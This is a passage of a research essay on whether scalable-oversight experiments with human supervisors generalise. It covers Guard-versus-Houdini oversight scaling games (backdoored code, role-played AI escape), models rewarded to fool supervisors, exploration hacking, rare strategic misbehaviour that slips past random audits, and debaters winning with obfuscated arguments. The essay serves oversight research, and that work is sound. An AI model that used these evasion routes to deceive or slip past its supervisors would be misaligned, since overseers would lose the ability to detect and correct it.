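A researcher can explain how an aid makes up for a particular weakness and then argue that it would do the same in the real task, rather than rely on a general resemblance. The CodeNames researchers think anyone who expects a result to generalise should give this kind of explanation.

Breaking the supervisor's work into steps helps in judging whether a result carries over. In Bowman and colleagues' reading task, a supervisor had to find the relevant passage, understand it, and decide which answer it supported. The chatbot helped with the first step and left the other two to the person. The same help should carry over to someone reviewing a program of 100,000 lines, who could probably recognise many faults once a model pointed to the right function, but not to someone checking a proof they can't follow, because their difficulty begins with understanding it.

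This kind of argument lets researchers measure the remaining steps separately. If a search tool locates 90% of the faults in a program, and reviewers recognise 60% of the faults they are shown, together they catch 54%. Perfecting the tool would raise this only to 60%, because the reviewers would still miss the other 40%. A researcher can find that limit with little effort by having programmers judge programs in which the suspicious lines are already marked.

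The argument also has to cover training. A tool that points to the right passage today may stop doing so if the model controls it and gets more reward for pointing elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' trained model persuaded a reader with a genuine quotation that didn't settle the question, so even an accurate quotation can direct attention to the wrong place.

### Varying the gap and fitting a trend

An experiment that tests only one capability gap between supervisor and system can't show how the result varies with the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as both the supervisor and the system become more capable. Their supervisors were all AI models, so their method is more useful than their numbers for studies with human supervisors.

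They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to detect or prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. They had AI models play each role against one another and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

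Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They expected skill at the game to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise by a steady amount with each extra point of general ability past some threshold, and level off once models play as well as the game allows, as happens in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

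They then used 14 models in four games meant to resemble oversight.

| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
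| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate does best in the last column, at 51.7%, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so this is almost no oversight. More encouragingly, more skilled judges did better but more skilled debaters did not, which is what the inventors of debate hoped for.

The percentages in the table allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Using stages can improve the chance of success. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable, the Guard has an even chance of success. With two stages of 200 points, each stage has a 76% chance of success,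 and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three equal stages, the chance that all succeed drops to 56%, because each stage is another opportunity to fail.

The trends are less certain than the reported decimals make them look. The 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena (1,103 to 1,377), so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger, and all the estimates in the last column assume that the linear trends continue beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave instead of training them to, and acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard, so the apparent trend in deception reflects programming ability.

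A researcher with human supervisors could vary the gap between the models and the supervisors by training models of several sizes, or by giving different groups 3, 10, 30 and 100 minutes. Even four points would show whether false positives rise steadily or suddenly over that range, but not whether the trend changes beyond it. If the false positive rate goes from 30% to 35% to 40%, 45% may seem a sensible guess for the next model, but the rate could jump to 90% if that model is the first to work beyond the supervisors' understanding. A trend is most believable when the researcher predicts the next point before measuring it.

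### Adding an incentive to fool the supervisor

Experimenters can also strengthen the inference by rewarding the model for fooling its supervisor, as in the CodeNames study. This gives the model a stronger incentive to deceive than a future model is likely to have. If an aid to the supervisor still works under these conditions, the analogy no longer depends on future models being indifferent to deception.

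The test still depends on the model really trying to fool the supervisor. UK AISI's agenda discusses exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. A strategic model might respond to the extra incentive by fooling the supervisor less than it could, and the supervisor's aid would then pass the test. UK AISI suggests deliberately training models to exploration hack so that researchers can learn to recognise it. This is a remote concern for the small models used so far, but it grows with the same capabilities that make it important to know whether results carry over.

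### Which conclusions an experiment can support

The easiest conclusion to support is that a failure can occur, because one sound example is enough. The supervisors don't have to be typical or the tasks representative, and a more capable model with the same incentive would have the same trick available. Even this conclusion takes care, as the dispute over Wen and colleagues' training shows, since a failure that depends on a model receiving only a small part of the story may not occur in a system that receives the full text.

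When researchers compare two oversight aids, they test both with the same people, questions and training, so many defects of the experiment affect both aids equally. The ranking can still reverse when conditions change. For example, debate's lead in accuracy over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. If the supervisors in an experiment lacked information, a researcher can reasonably claim that one aid is better for supervisors with that handicap, but should repeat the comparison under a second handicap before claiming more.

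Experiments give poor estimates of how often supervisors will be misled. The rate depends on the mix of tasks, the share of wrong outputs, the people, the model and the amount of training, and researchers choose all of these for convenience. Screening out careless participants or cutting the answer options from four to two also changes the rate. A false positive rate of 65% after training is therefore better read as "much worse than before" than as a forecast.

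No stand-in experiment can show by itself that a method is safe. Even if failures happen at random, experts could check 3,000 outputs and find none, and the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 failures in a million outputs. A capable model's failures might not be random. If a model misbehaved only in the one situation in 10,000 where it mattered most, a random check of 3,000 outputs would have a 74% chance of missing every such case. UK AISI makes the same point about its mathematical guarantees, saying that a proof that limits failures to a tiny share of cases offers little protection if the model can choose those cases.

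### What a safety argument needs from human judges

If experiments can't establish safety alone, they can still supply parts of a larger argument. UK AISI's alignment team organises its work around safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for every claim. Its sketch for a model trained through debate has four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
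2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the model plays it well.
3. The model will behave similarly once in use.
4. Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

Most of the evidence about people belongs under the second claim, because human judges decide who wins. The argument can still hold if judges make mistakes at random. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But if a question misleads 60% of people, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. Anyone making a safety argument therefore needs to know which mistakes people share.

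Whether a result carries over also depends on whether a more capable model can find the questions that supervisors get wrong. Researchers on the UK AISI team propose assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, and then designing a debate that a dishonest debater can't win by steering it towards those questions. If that share is 1%, a debate that put one random question to a judge would go wrong 1% of the time, but a dishonest debater who could choose the question might win every time. An experiment that only samples questions at random will miss this, so the experimenter also has to let a person or a model search for questions that people get wrong.

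Even a good judge may face arguments that nobody can refute in time. UK AISI cites earlier human trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous wording or obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning whose flaw is very hard to find. The OpenAI researchers proposed cross-examination to fix the ambiguity, but more recent trials, including Michael and colleagues', left it out. Theorists have since designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, and UK AISI wants researchers to test it with people. The theory behind such methods assumes that small changes in the input don't produce large changes in the output. Researchers could check this with human judges by rewording an argument without changing its meaning and counting how many verdicts change.

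UK AISI also asks how to make the best use of the judges. One question is whether to give more weight to confident verdicts, which helps only if those verdicts are more likely to be correct. Another is how much time to allow for each verdict. Judges who spend 20 minutes on each verdict instead of five produce a quarter as many, so the extra care has to improve training by more than the lost verdicts would have.

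The third claim, about behaviour in use, requires evidence that the judges stay as good as they were in the study. UK AISI wants researchers to study this in people who audit AI systems for sabotage. These auditors' attention may fade when nearly all the work they see is harmless, and they may not know the code they are reviewing. Researchers would have to watch auditors for weeks, plant a few known faults in their ordinary work, and compare how many the auditors catch at the beginning and at the end.
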